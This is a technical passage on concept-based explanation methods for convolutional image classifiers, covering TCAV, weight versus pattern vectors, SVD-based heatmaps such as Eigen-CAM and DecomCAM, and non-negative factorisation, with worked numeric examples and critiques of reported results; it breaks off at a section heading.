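The human evaluation doesn't settle this either. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two explanations of the same prediction and rated which was more reasonable on a five-point scale, with 200 ratings from at least 40 workers for each comparison. On average they preferred the concept maps to CAM, Grad-CAM and a baseline that names single channels. But the workers couldn't see inside the network, so they were judging whether an explanation sounded sensible, which favors explanations with labels. In a second experiment, workers saw two networks make the same prediction and judged from the explanations which network was more trustworthy. Concept maps were better than CAM at helping them choose ResNet-50 over weaker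 networks, but only about as good as Grad-CAM or marginally better.

### When concepts overlap

In the worked example, q₁ and q₂ are perpendicular, so each coefficient is just w·q_i. Real concept vectors overlap. For example, a sofa detector and an armchair detector will rely on many of the same channels.

We now keep w = (3, 2, 1) and a = (2, 1, 4) but replace the second concept vector with q₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). On its own, concept 1 still has a coefficient of 3 and contributes 6. When we add concept 2, least squares gives coefficients of 1.5 and 2.5, and the contributions become 3 and 5. The contribution of concept 1 has halved, although the network, the image and q₁ are unchanged. The total is still 12, including a residual of 4.

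So "the sofa contributed 9.3%" describes the sofa's contribution relative to the other concepts on the list. If the concept vectors are linearly dependent, the coefficients aren't unique. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) includes this decomposition in its comparisons and assumes linear independence when it does. Its own method picks subspaces by their relevance to the class.

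The order of selection matters too. Suppose w = (3, 3, 0) and the dictionary contains "wheel" at (1, 0, 0), "window" at (0, 1, 0) and "car" at (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The greedy search picks "car" first because it leaves the shortest residual of any single concept. If the search then adds "wheel" and stops at two concepts, the result is 3.6 parts car and 0.6 parts wheel, with a residual of length 1.34. Three parts wheel and three parts window would have matched w exactly. Refitting makes the coefficients for a given list of concepts independent of the selection order, but the list itself still depends on that order.

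### Testing one concept at a time

Concept vectors can also be used without dividing the score among them. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random images. They run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images. Some of their experiments used only 30 images from a search engine.

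*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that both methods share this recipe for finding vectors and differ in what they do with them. Instead of splitting w, Kim and colleagues measure how fast the logit rises when the activations move along the concept vector v:

S = ∇y · v

Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, then reports the fraction of the class's images for which S is positive. A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for almost every zebra photo. Because any set of images produces some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The results on two widely used networks matched common sense for red in fire engines and stripes in zebras.

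TCAV is closely related to Grad-CAM. Kim and colleagues flatten the layer, so the concept vector v has an entry for every channel at every location. If each channel's entry is the same at every location, S equals α·v times the number of locations, where α is the Grad-CAM direction. The test then checks whether α·v is positive, which means that the angle between the two vectors is less than 90°.

The sensitivities don't add up to the logit. For the head with w = (3, 2, 1), ignoring locations, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have sensitivities of 3 and 2, even for an image with a = (0, 0, 4), in which neither concept is present. A sensitivity is a rate of change, and becomes a contribution only when multiplied by the amount of the concept in the image. Overlapping concepts are also counted more than once. Adding (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the list adds a sensitivity of 3.4 without reducing the first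 two, so the total grows with every related concept tested. The method also gives no residual to show what the list has missed.

With a nonlinear head, S also describes only the effect of small changes to the activations. For the saturated logit min(1, h₁ + h₂), every concept has zero sensitivity at (1, 1). *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) therefore moves the activations a finite distance along the concept vector and measures how the output changes.

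The TCAV score discards even more information, because it counts only signs. With a pooled linear head, the gradient at the last layer is the same for every image, so S has the same sign for all of them and a single run can only return 0 or 1. Intermediate scores, where possible, can be unstable. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that more example images make the concept vector more precise but may not steady the score of a neutral concept, because its sensitivity stays near zero and keeps changing sign. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, on which a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. Under a Gaussian model, one vector trained on all the examples can then match the average of many separately trained vectors, with no more variance.

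### Read-out directions and patterns

Both methods take the weights of a classifier as the direction of a concept. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show why this can be wrong, using the example of a scientist who wants to know which brain sensors pick up a signal. The same argument applies to a CNN's channels.

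Suppose one channel contains a signal s plus a disturbance d, such as a heartbeat, and another contains only the disturbance:

a = (s + d, d)

The best way to recover s is to subtract the second channel from the first, so a good classifier learns the weights (1, −1). But when s increases by 1, the activations move by (1, 0), so the direction that extracts the signal differs from the pattern the signal produces. The second channel's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second channel contains none of the signal.

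The irrelevant channel can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2), because the second channel helps cancel the noise in the first. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second alone, and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

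For a single read-out direction q, the pattern p follows from the data:

p = Cov(a, q·a) / Var(q·a)

Each entry is the covariance of one channel with the read-out, divided by the read-out's variance. In the heartbeat example, the read-out is s. If s and d are uncorrelated, the first channel's covariance with s is Var(s) and the second's is 0, which gives (1, 0). *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses the matrix version of this formula to find the brain areas that contribute to a speech decoder's output.

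The weights alone aren't enough to recover the pattern. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows that when the disturbance changes direction, the optimal weights change direction too, even though the signal's direction stays the same. In its tests on VGG-16, directions learned from data captured more of the information in a unit's input than the unit's own weights did.

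TCAV's result can depend on whether it uses the classifier's direction or the pattern. In the heartbeat example, suppose a class has the weights w = (1, −1), so its logit is s and does not depend on d. The classifier for d is (0, 1), which reads the second channel. The sensitivity along this direction is w·(0, 1) = −1, which wrongly suggests that the heartbeat lowers the logit. An increase in d moves the activations along the pattern (1, 1), which gives the correct sensitivity, w·(1, 1) = 0.

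In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this on trained networks. For a concept that is either present or absent, their pattern-based concept vector is the mean activation of the images with the concept minus the mean activation of those without it. They planted concepts themselves so that they could find the true direction by comparing an image's activations with and without the concept. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion collection, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated images of birds whose class depends on a single part, such as the beak.

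On all three datasets and at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the pattern vectors were closer to the true direction than vectors from a support vector machine (SVM), the usual classifier. The SVM vectors separated the two sets of images better, which is what they are trained to do.

The bird networks had to use the defining part, so a TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Pattern vectors reached the maximum distance from 0.5 on VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, while classifier vectors did not. On ResNet-18, every method reached the maximum, but this may be weak evidence about the vectors because ResNet-18 has a pooled linear head. If Pahde and colleagues took the activations just before the pooling, even a random vector would have scored 0 or 1.

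They then used the vectors to make networks unlearn the timestamp, by fine-tuning with a penalty on the squared sensitivity S². The table gives the share of relevance that fell on the timestamp, where lower is better.

| Network | Before | SVM vector | Pattern vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The improvement is large on VGG-16 and slight on the other two. For band-aids, which occur naturally in the skin images, the share on VGG-16 fell from 0.51 to 0.31 with the pattern vector and to 0.46 with the SVM vector. On ResNet-18, when every test image had a timestamp pasted into it, the pattern vector raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the best classifier vector. However, the pattern vector also lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76.

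Pattern vectors, however, can mix correlated concepts. Suppose stripes appear along (1, 0) and grass along (0, 1), and grass is present in 80% of the striped images but only 20% of the others. The difference of means is then (1, 0.6), which includes grass, while a classifier could learn the correct direction, (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work, and they recommend classifier vectors for detecting whether a concept is present.

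Interpretable Basis Decomposition needs directions that detect concepts. The class weights w are themselves a read-out direction, and each term s_i q_i·a multiplies a detector's output by a coefficient. This is a legitimate way to account for the score, as long as we don't interpret q_i as the change that a concept such as a sofa makes to the activations.

The same caution applies to calling α "the" direction of a class. α describes how the head computes the class score from the layer, but the class may appear in the layer along a different direction. The two directions are guaranteed to match only in special cases, such as when all channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A negative entry in α may mean that the channel holds evidence against the class, or only that it helps cancel a disturbance.

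Splitting the direction can then make the explanation worse. With s = 1 and d = 5, the heartbeat example has activations (6, 5) and a logit of 1. A single map along (1, −1) shows 1, which is the signal. Separate maps for the two channels show 6 and −5. These values come almost entirely from the disturbance, which cancels in the logit, but they look like strong evidence for and against the class.

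### Where the names come from

With this method, people can find only the concepts they thought to annotate. Outlining 660 concepts by hand takes a lot of work, and those concepts still left most of the average ResNet-50 explanation unnamed. The size of the residual at least shows how much is unnamed. TCAV doesn't show this gap, but its users can test any concept for which they can collect a few dozen images.

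Vision-language models make it easier to obtain named concept directions. CLIP, the best known, places images and texts in a common space, so a photo of a dog lies near the words "a dog". *TextCAVs* (2024) trains a linear map between the features of the network under study and CLIP's, which turns a written phrase into a concept vector without example images for that phrase. *LG-CAV* (2024) uses CLIP to score how well a description fits each image in a common pool, and trains the concept vector to match those scores. The paper reports better concept vectors than earlier methods on four datasets and nine architectures.

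*Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) instead starts with a vector and searches 20,000 candidate texts for a name. To check the method, it used vectors that each stood for a known class. The names fitted every class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, except "frog". On handwritten digits, the vector for "one" was named "makefile". These were easy cases, because each had one clear answer and CLIP recognises the classes well.

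These methods reduce the effort of labeling, but they don't make the concept names more reliable, because an error in CLIP becomes an error in the explanation. They also use a much larger dictionary, and a small residual is informative only when the dictionary is small. In a layer with 1024 channels, any 1024 linearly independent vectors can reproduce w exactly if negative coefficients are allowed, whatever the vectors are called.

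Other methods look for directions in the activations without using labels. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) and *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) both do this and keep the leftover directions as an explicit residual. People then name the directions these methods find.

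## Orthogonal components of the feature maps

One way to find directions without labels is to look for the patterns that account for most of the activity in the feature maps, usually with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD breaks a matrix into perpendicular components. With the right weighting, these components add up exactly to the Grad-CAM map. But SVD ranks them by size, not by their effect on the logit. It also makes them perpendicular even if the network's own features are not, so a component may not be a reason for the prediction.

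### Singular value decomposition and Eigen-CAM

Write the feature maps of one image as a matrix A with one row per channel and one column per location, so that each column is an activation vector. SVD writes this matrix as a sum:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u_q is a direction of length 1 with one entry per channel, and each v_q is a map of length 1 with one entry per location. The singular value σ_q gives the size of the component. The directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the maps. Projecting the activation vectors onto u_q gives the component map σ_q v_q.

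The first direction, u₁, is the unit vector u that maximizes the sum of squared projections, Σ_ij (u·a_ij)². Each later direction maximizes the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Many papers call this sum the variance, which is strictly correct only after subtracting the mean activation vector from every column. SVD with that subtraction is principal component analysis (PCA). Without the subtraction, the first component tends to align with the mean activation vector.

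*Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) uses the first component map of the last convolutional layer as the heatmap, without a gradient or class score. If that layer ends in a ReLU, we can take all entries of u₁ to be non-negative, because replacing every entry with its absolute value never lowers the sum of squares. As with Score-CAM, the direction then can't represent evidence against a class.

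Eigen-CAM's reported localisation error on the ImageNet validation images was lower than Grad-CAM's for two networks: 47.67% against 56.51% for VGG-16, and 53.02% against 71.16% for AlexNet. On ResNet-101, plain CAM did better, with an error of 48.34% against Eigen-CAM's 55.26%. Muhammad and Yeasin say that the earlier methods' figures cover only correct predictions, whereas theirs cover all 50,000 images, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

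Eigen-CAM maps show what is prominent in the layer, which in most ImageNet photos is the object, so they can fail to explain the prediction. VGG-16 classified one photo as "dogsled" with probability 0.543 and gave "collie" only 0.133, but the Eigen-CAM map highlighted the collie. When Muhammad and Yeasin added noise that changed the predicted class, the Grad-CAM map changed and the Eigen-CAM map stayed almost the same. They present this as robustness, but it means that the Eigen-CAM map can't explain why the prediction changed.

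### Splitting the Grad-CAM map

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DecomCAM*, bring the class in by weighting the feature maps before the SVD. They multiply each feature map by its Grad-CAM weight α_k, keep the P channels with the largest weights, and stack the results into a matrix S. They then apply SVD to S and keep the first Q component maps:

F_q = u_qᵀS

If we keep all channels and all components, these maps split the Grad-CAM map exactly. Before its ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is the sum of the rows of S, which we can write as 1ᵀS, where 1 is a vector of ones. The directions u_q form a complete perpendicular set, so the matrix U with these directions as columns satisfies UUᵀ = I. Therefore

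1ᵀS = 1ᵀUUᵀS = Σ_q (1·u_q) F_q

Each component contributes its map times the sum of the entries of its direction. With a pooled linear head, the Grad-CAM map adds up to the logit minus its bias, so the components split the score too:

y − b = Σ_q σ_q (1·u_q)(1·v_q)

For the dog from the start of the report, suppose one channel responds to ears and the other to snouts. The activation vector is (3, 1) at the ear, (1, 3) at the snout and (0, 0) at a patch of sky. With α = (1, 1), the singular values are 4 and 2, with directions along (1, 1) and (1, −1).

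| Map | Ear | Snout | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0 |
| F₂ | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The entries of u₁ add up to 1.41, and the Grad-CAM map is 1.41 times F₁. The entries of u₂ add up to zero, so F₂ contributes nothing to the score at any location, although it is the only map that distinguishes the ear from the snout.

The component maps are perpendicular over locations, meaning that multiplying two maps' values at each location and adding up the products gives zero, but their directions in the layer generally aren't perpendicular. At each location, F_q = u_q·(α ⊙ a) = (u_q ⊙ α)·a, where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so DecomCAM projects the activation vector a onto u_q ⊙ α. If α were (1, 2) and the second channel's activations were half as large, S and its component maps would stay the same, but the two directions would lie along (1, 2) and (1, −2),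 about 127 degrees apart.

*Decom-CAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the method, multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the channel's average gradient. With all components kept, the same derivation gives the HiResCAM map instead of the Grad-CAM map.

### DecomCAM's final map

DecomCAM doesn't keep this exact split. It stretches each component map to the size of the image and rescales its values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the example, F₁ becomes (1, 1, 0) and F₂ becomes (1, 0, 0.5). In F₂, the sky, which has no activation, gets a higher value than the snout. SVD also leaves the sign of each component arbitrary, since reversing the signs of both u_q and v_q leaves their product unchanged. With the opposite sign, F₂ would become (0, 1, 0.5) and highlight the snout instead of the ear. Rescaling also removes each component's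 magnitude, so a small component can look as strong as a large one.

To combine the component maps, Yang and colleagues blur the image, restore the sharp original where one map is high, and measure how much the class score rises above that of the fully blurred image. They repeat this for each map and apply a softmax to the increases to get the maps' weights. This has an advantage over ranking by singular value because it directly measures each region's effect on the output. But as in Score-CAM, the softmax makes every weight positive, so no component can count against the class, and the final map no longer adds up to the logit.

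They tested DecomCAM on CLIP, using the similarity between the image and a text such as "dog" as the class score. For CLIP's ResNet-50x4, the table shows localisation accuracy in percent, again measured by comparing boxes, and the number of components used on each dataset.

| Dataset | Components | Grad-CAM | Eigen-CAM | DecomCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, single objects | 1 | 32.61 | 41.74 | 57.01 |
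| COCO, several objects | 20 | 9.86 | 11.48 | 17.83 |
| PartImageNet, object parts | 10 | 5.65 | 11.88 | 12.24 |

DecomCAM's largest gain, on ImageNetV2, came from a single component, so it must be due to the choice of channels and the first singular vector and is not evidence for using several directions. On COCO, DecomCAM used 20 components and also did clearly better. On object parts, where separation should matter most, it was only slightly better than Eigen-CAM, and on the larger ResNet-50x16 the two scored almost the same, at 11.17 and 11.18.

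EigenGradCAM also takes the first component of gradient-weighted feature maps, but it scored only 2.44% on ImageNetV2, compared with 57.01% for the other method. Because the two methods are so similar, details such as channel selection or the sign of the component must greatly affect the score.

With ten components, DecomCAM also beat Grad-CAM on the insertion test, by 52.67 to 47.56. Their deletion scores were almost equal, at 12.87 and 12.80 (lower is better). The 2023 paper reports the same scores for Decom-CAM. The two formulas agree only when the gradient is the same at every location, so it's unclear which one produced these results.

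Yang and colleagues tested the components on PASCAL-Part, a collection of photos with outlined object parts. The first component matched an annotated part in 67.17% of cases by the box measure, and its brightest point always fell inside some part. They saw more noise from the third component on. A match with any part counts as a hit, so a map that only locates the object can score well. For airplanes, the components hit the body at a rate of 0.6 and the stern at 0.22, with lower rates for wings, engines and wheels. Yang and colleagues take these rates as a sign of which parts the model relies on, but the body is also the largest part and the easiest to hit. Evidence that the method separates the reasons for a prediction would require different components to consistently match different parts of the same object.

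### GFR-CAM and principal component analysis

*GFR-CAM*, a 2025 workshop paper by Safavigerdini, Yaghooti and colleagues, argues that the later components of PCA are often noise and proposes a different procedure to get more meaningful ones. Like Eigen-CAM, the procedure doesn't use the class. It first computes the leading eigenvector ν₁ of the matrix Σ₁ = E[aaᵀ], where E is the average over locations. The first map is the projection z₁ = ν₁·a. The procedure then orthogonalizes a chosen family of functions of z₁ by the Gram-Schmidt method and subtracts from the activations everything that these functions can predict. The leading eigenvector of what remains gives the second direction, and the process repeats.

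The choice of functions determines whether this differs from PCA. If the family is linear, the only function at the first step is z₁ itself. Write λ₁ for the average of z₁². The part of a that z₁ predicts is

E[a z₁] z₁ / λ₁ = Σ₁ν₁ z₁ / λ₁ = ν₁z₁

so the remainder is d = a − ν₁z₁, and

E[ddᵀ] = Σ₁ − λ₁ν₁ν₁ᵀ

This matrix has the same eigenvectors as Σ₁, except that the eigenvalue of ν₁ is now zero. The next direction is therefore the second eigenvector of Σ₁, as in PCA without subtracting the mean, which is the same as SVD. Yaghooti, Raviv and Sinopoli (2023) introduced the procedure in *Gram-Schmidt Methods for Unsupervised Feature Extraction and Selection* and state that it reduces to PCA for this family. If the family included squares or products, the procedure would also remove whatever a quadratic function of z₁ can predict, and the second direction could differ.

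Safavigerdini and colleagues tried linear, quadratic and cubic families, which took 0.45, 0.91 and 2.21 seconds, and chose the linear one as the best compromise between speed and quality. With this choice, GFR-CAM should produce the same maps as Eigen-CAM extended to more components. But on ResNet-50, GFR-CAM scored −58.7 on ROAD, a test that removes image regions in order of heat, while Eigen-CAM scored −16.2 (lower is better). The Gram-Schmidt step can't explain the gap, because it comes after the first map. Possible causes include subtracting the mean in only one of the implementations, or a difference in sign.

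The main table for ResNet-50 reports results for only the first component. Average Drop is the percentage by which the network's confidence falls when its input contains only the highlighted region.

| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 12.73 | 67.22 |
| HiResCAM | 14.35 | 5.07 |
| GFR-CAM, first component | 11.17 | 20.27 |

GFR-CAM has the lowest Average Drop but a far worse ADCC than Grad-CAM. ADCC is the harmonic mean of one minus the Average Drop, the coherency (how stable the map is when recomputed from the masked image) and one minus the complexity (how much of the image the map covers). GFR-CAM's averages for these are 0.888, 0.917 and 0.691, which give an ADCC of about 82 out of 100, but the reported value is 20. Computing ADCC for each image and then averaging could give a lower value, but not below about 50, because the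 harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1 is never less than their sum minus 2. The ADCC column therefore doesn't fit the paper's formula, and the apparent trade-off between Average Drop and ADCC may not be real.

The Average Drop column also has a problem. On a standard ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last layer, so their scores should be equal, but they differ by 1.62 points. That is more than GFR-CAM's 1.56-point lead over Grad-CAM.

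Safavigerdini and colleagues report measurements of the later components only on Swin-T, which is a transformer rather than a CNN. The Average Drop was 80.43 for GFR-CAM's second component and 87.21 for its third, compared with 91.31 and 94.23 for Eigen-CAM's. With only the region from GFR-CAM's second component visible, the network's confidence fell by about four fifths on average. These measurements can't show whether the components are noise or distinct parts of an object, since one part may not be enough to recognise the object. The evidence that they are distinct parts consists of example images, such as one of a lizard whose head and limbs appear in different maps. Safavigerdini and colleagues found that maps beyond the third were often redundant.

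### Merging the components into one map

*CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) combines all the components into one map. It deals mainly with networks trained without labels, which have no class score to explain. Its Multivec-EigenCAM method takes the absolute value of each component map, multiplies it by σ_q/σ₁, and adds the results. Since the component map already contains σ_q, a component's influence is proportional to the square of its singular value.

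In the ear and snout example, the merged map is (3.54, 3.54, 0). The absolute value removes the sign that distinguished the ear from the snout, so the map is as entangled as Grad-CAM's. The method uses several directions to improve coverage rather than to separate the reasons for a prediction.

They also replace SVD with the Tucker decomposition, which treats the feature maps as a three-dimensional block of channels, rows and columns. They argue that SVD loses spatial relationships when it flattens the grid into a list of locations. The Tucker saliency map (TSM) uses the first channel direction of this decomposition, and MTSM merges all the channel directions. The table gives the Average Drop on the ImageNet validation set.

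| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 13.01 | 17.58 | 32.49 |
| Eigen-CAM | 38.51 | 47.32 | 36.24 |
| Multivec-EigenCAM | 22.69 | 25.64 | 37.93 |
| TSM | 16.86 | 26.74 | 30.85 |
| MTSM | 16.27 | 22.02 | 31.78 |

Merging all components improved Eigen-CAM on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 but made little difference to TSM except on VGG-16. On ConvNeXt, both merged versions did slightly worse than the single-direction ones.

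TSM's large lead over Eigen-CAM is surprising, because both should use the same direction. Like Eigen-CAM, the Tucker decomposition finds the channel directions by flattening the block into a matrix of channels by locations. It also rotates the row and column axes, but this doesn't affect the channel directions if it keeps all of those axes, as in Bouayed and colleagues' formulas. The improvement probably has another source. TSM takes the absolute value of the map, so the arbitrary sign doesn't affect it, whereas an Eigen-CAM map with the wrong sign would show the object as cold and the background as hot. Subtracting the mean in only one of the two methods could also produce a gap. Bouayed and colleagues didn't test the absolute value separately from the decomposition.

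### Large components and relevant components

The main objection to all these methods is that a large component may have little effect on the logit. This is clearly true of Eigen-CAM. If a channel responds strongly to grass but has zero weight for the class, grass can still dominate the first component. DecomCAM removes that channel by multiplying by α before the SVD.

However, it doesn't remove large contributions that cancel. Take the heartbeat example again, where one channel holds a signal plus a disturbance, another holds only the disturbance, and α = (1, −1). Suppose the signal is 1 at both locations and the disturbance is 5 on the left and 0 on the right. The activation vectors are then (6, 5) and (1, 0), and

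S = [6 1; −5 0]

The Grad-CAM map is (1, 1), for a logit of 2. The SVD splits it as follows.

| | Share of the sum of squares | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 99.3% | 1.09 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| Component 2 | 0.7% | −0.09 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Keeping only the first component would retain 99.3% of the variance, as these papers use the word, but lose 40% of the score. The 2023 version of Decom-CAM supports its use of a few components with curves showing that they capture most of the variance, but this example shows that such curves don't measure how much of the logit those components retain. DecomCAM's choice of channels can cause an even larger error. If it kept only the channel with the largest weight, it would drop the negative channel and give a total of 7 instead of 2.

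*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) addresses the objection by ranking directions with a combination of gradients and activations, because a direction with high variance might not affect the output. To find the directions, it averages each feature map over its locations and applies SVD to the resulting vectors from a whole dataset. The directions are therefore the same for all images, unlike those of Eigen-CAM or DecomCAM.

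Graziani and colleagues' general formula multiplies the gradient's projection onto u_q by the activation's projection onto u_q. These products add up to the dot product of the gradient and the activation, so with a linear head they sum to the logit minus its bias. For CNNs, they instead multiply gradient and activation channel by channel and then project the result onto u_q. With pooled activations (1, 1), a gradient of (1, 0) and directions along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the general formula gives scores of 1 and 0, but the CNN version gives 0.71 and 0.71, even though the image has no activation along (1, −1). The sign of u_q is arbitrary, but reversing it reverses the sign of the score in the CNN version. To get a ranking for each class, they compare the class's average score with the distribution of scores over all other classes.

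The paper ablated each class's top five directions in Inception V3 by zeroing the weights with the largest entries in those directions. This lowered validation accuracy from 0.762 to 0.676, while zeroing random weights lowered it only to 0.734. The selected directions therefore identify weights that matter. But the test removes all the information in the affected weights, not just the part along the chosen direction, and the comparison with random weights doesn't show whether ranking by sensitivity works better than ranking by variance.

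PCA can also be applied to a later layer than the one used for the heatmap. In *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, Omae and Takahashi (2025) study CNNs that apply PCA to the output of a fully connected layer and classify the result with an SVM. Each principal component is a single number, so they can compute its gradients at the last convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM does for a logit. Their PCA-Grad-CAM draws one map of the regions that raise the component and another of the regions that lower it.

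If the classifier is linear, its score is a sum of the principal components p_b times weights β_b, plus a constant. Gradients add up in the same way, so the Grad-CAM direction for the score is

α = Σ_b β_b α⁽ᵇ⁾

where α⁽ᵇ⁾ is the Grad-CAM direction for component b. The component maps before the ReLU, multiplied by β_b, therefore add up to the Grad-CAM map of the class. Without the weights β_b, a map shows what drives a component but not whether that component matters to the class. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) goes further and uses relevance instead of variance to choose the directions themselves.

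### Perpendicular by construction

SVD always returns perpendicular components, a problem that better ranking doesn't solve. In the dog example, the ear channel's map is (3, 1, 0) and the snout channel's is (1, 3, 0). These maps overlap, so they aren't perpendicular, and SVD instead returns their sum and difference, up to scaling. Each of these components mixes two factors that were already in separate channels, although Yang and colleagues argue that perpendicular directions help to disentangle the factors behind a prediction.

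SVD works better when the features occupy separate channels and locations. If a person activates one set of channels on the left of the picture and a chair activates another set on the right, the two patterns are perpendicular, and SVD recovers them as long as their singular values differ. This may be why the most convincing examples from Yang and colleagues are pairs of objects, such as a person with a chair and a horse with a dog. Parts of one object often share channels and locations, which makes them harder for SVD to separate.

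Perpendicular components also have a practical advantage, because keeping another component in SVD never changes the contributions of the earlier ones. In Interpretable Basis Decomposition, adding the concept "armchair" can change the contribution of "sofa".

Graziani and colleagues clustered the images that most strongly activated each direction. Most singular vectors had only one cluster, while many single channels had two or more. When 30 people were asked to pick out which of five images didn't belong to a concept, their accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.2 for guessing. But the top direction for "police van" responded both to parts of vans and to dogs. Graziani and colleagues split it into two directions, each pointing to the centre of one cluster, and these directions were no longer perpendicular. They therefore start by assuming that concepts are perpendicular and drop the assumption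 where it fails. Non-negative factorisation doesn't require perpendicular components, but it allows only non-negative values.

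## Parts found by non-negative factorisation, clustering and sparse coding

After a ReLU, every activation is zero or positive, so it makes sense to rebuild the activations from non-negative pieces that are only added, never subtracted. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) does this, and its components often look like parts of objects, such as a head, a leg or a wheel. Clustering and sparse autoencoders find directions in related ways.

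All of these methods find directions that reconstruct the activations well, so a second step must compute how much each direction contributes to the logit. This computation is exact for a linear head. The directions themselves are less certain, because different sets can fit the same activations equally well.

### Factorising with non-negative values

For NMF it is convenient to turn the matrix A around, so that it has one row per location and one column per channel. NMF looks for two smaller matrices with

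A ≈ UW, where no entry of U or W is negative

Each row of W is a direction, written d_q here, and each column of U is a component map with one value per location. The user chooses the number of directions, and an algorithm then makes the sum of squared differences between A and UW as small as it can.

Take a layer with three channels that respond to ears, fur and paws, and two directions, d₁ = (2, 1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1, 2). They rebuild these four locations exactly:

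| Location | Activation vector | Map 1 (head) | Map 2 (leg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Leg | (0, 2, 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Head resting on a leg | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Sky | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Both directions use the fur channel, so the angle between them is about 78 degrees. SVD would return perpendicular directions, and the second would contain negative values.

With a pooled linear head, the logit splits along these directions. If w holds the class weights and u_q is the average of map q, then

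y − b = Σ_q u_q (w·d_q) + the contribution of whatever UW fails to rebuild

For w = (3, 1, −1), the head direction adds 7 for each unit in its map and the leg direction subtracts 1. The sign of a component's contribution comes from w, so a component can count against the class even though its direction has no negative entries, unlike in Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM.

NMF directions are patterns in the sense of Haufe and colleagues, meaning that they describe what a part adds to the activations. To find the maps for a new image, one therefore fits all the directions together by least squares with non-negative coefficients, rather than projecting the activations onto each direction. At the head location, for example, the projection onto d₂ is 1 because of the fur, although map 2 is zero there.

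In this example the two directions are the only ones that work, apart from their order and scale, because the head has no paw activation and the leg has no ear activation. Without such zeros, the answer can be ambiguous. The earlier dog had an activation vector of (3, 1) at the ear and (1, 3) at the snout. Both of these factorisations are exact:

| Directions | Ear component at (ear, snout) | Snout component at (ear, snout) |
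|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Suppose the head sums only the first channel over the two locations, which gives a logit of 4. Under the first factorisation, the ear component contributes 4 and the snout component 0. Under the second, the ear component contributes 3 and the snout component 1. Both factorisations account for the full logit, but they divide it differently between the two components.

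### Parts without labels

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) brought NMF to CNNs in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*. They stacked the activations at locations in several images into one matrix, so that a direction has the same meaning in every image. They preferred NMF to PCA because positive and negative entries in PCA components cancel, which makes a single component hard to interpret.

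On photographs of gymnasts, one direction in VGG-19's last convolutional layer covered most of the body. Two directions separated the midsection from the limbs, and three separated the arms from the legs. A fourth covered the balance beam. Collins and colleagues scored the directions' maps against outlined parts by dividing the overlap between map and part by their combined area. For cows, the maps scored 41% on heads, 59% on necks and torsos, and 22% on legs. A model trained on part outlines scored 42%, 61% and 31%. The gap was wider for horses. On heads, the maps scored 29% and the trained model scored 47%.

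These are good results for a method that uses no part labels, but the factorisation doesn't use the class score either. With four directions for motorbike photos, one located people, who appear in 60% of those photos. The presence of people could be a reason for the prediction "motorbike", or people could merely be common in these photos.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues introduced ICE (invertible concept-based explanation), which links each NMF direction to the class by scoring it with TCAV. According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), they compared k-means clustering, PCA and NMF, and NMF gave the most interpretable concepts.

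### CRAFT

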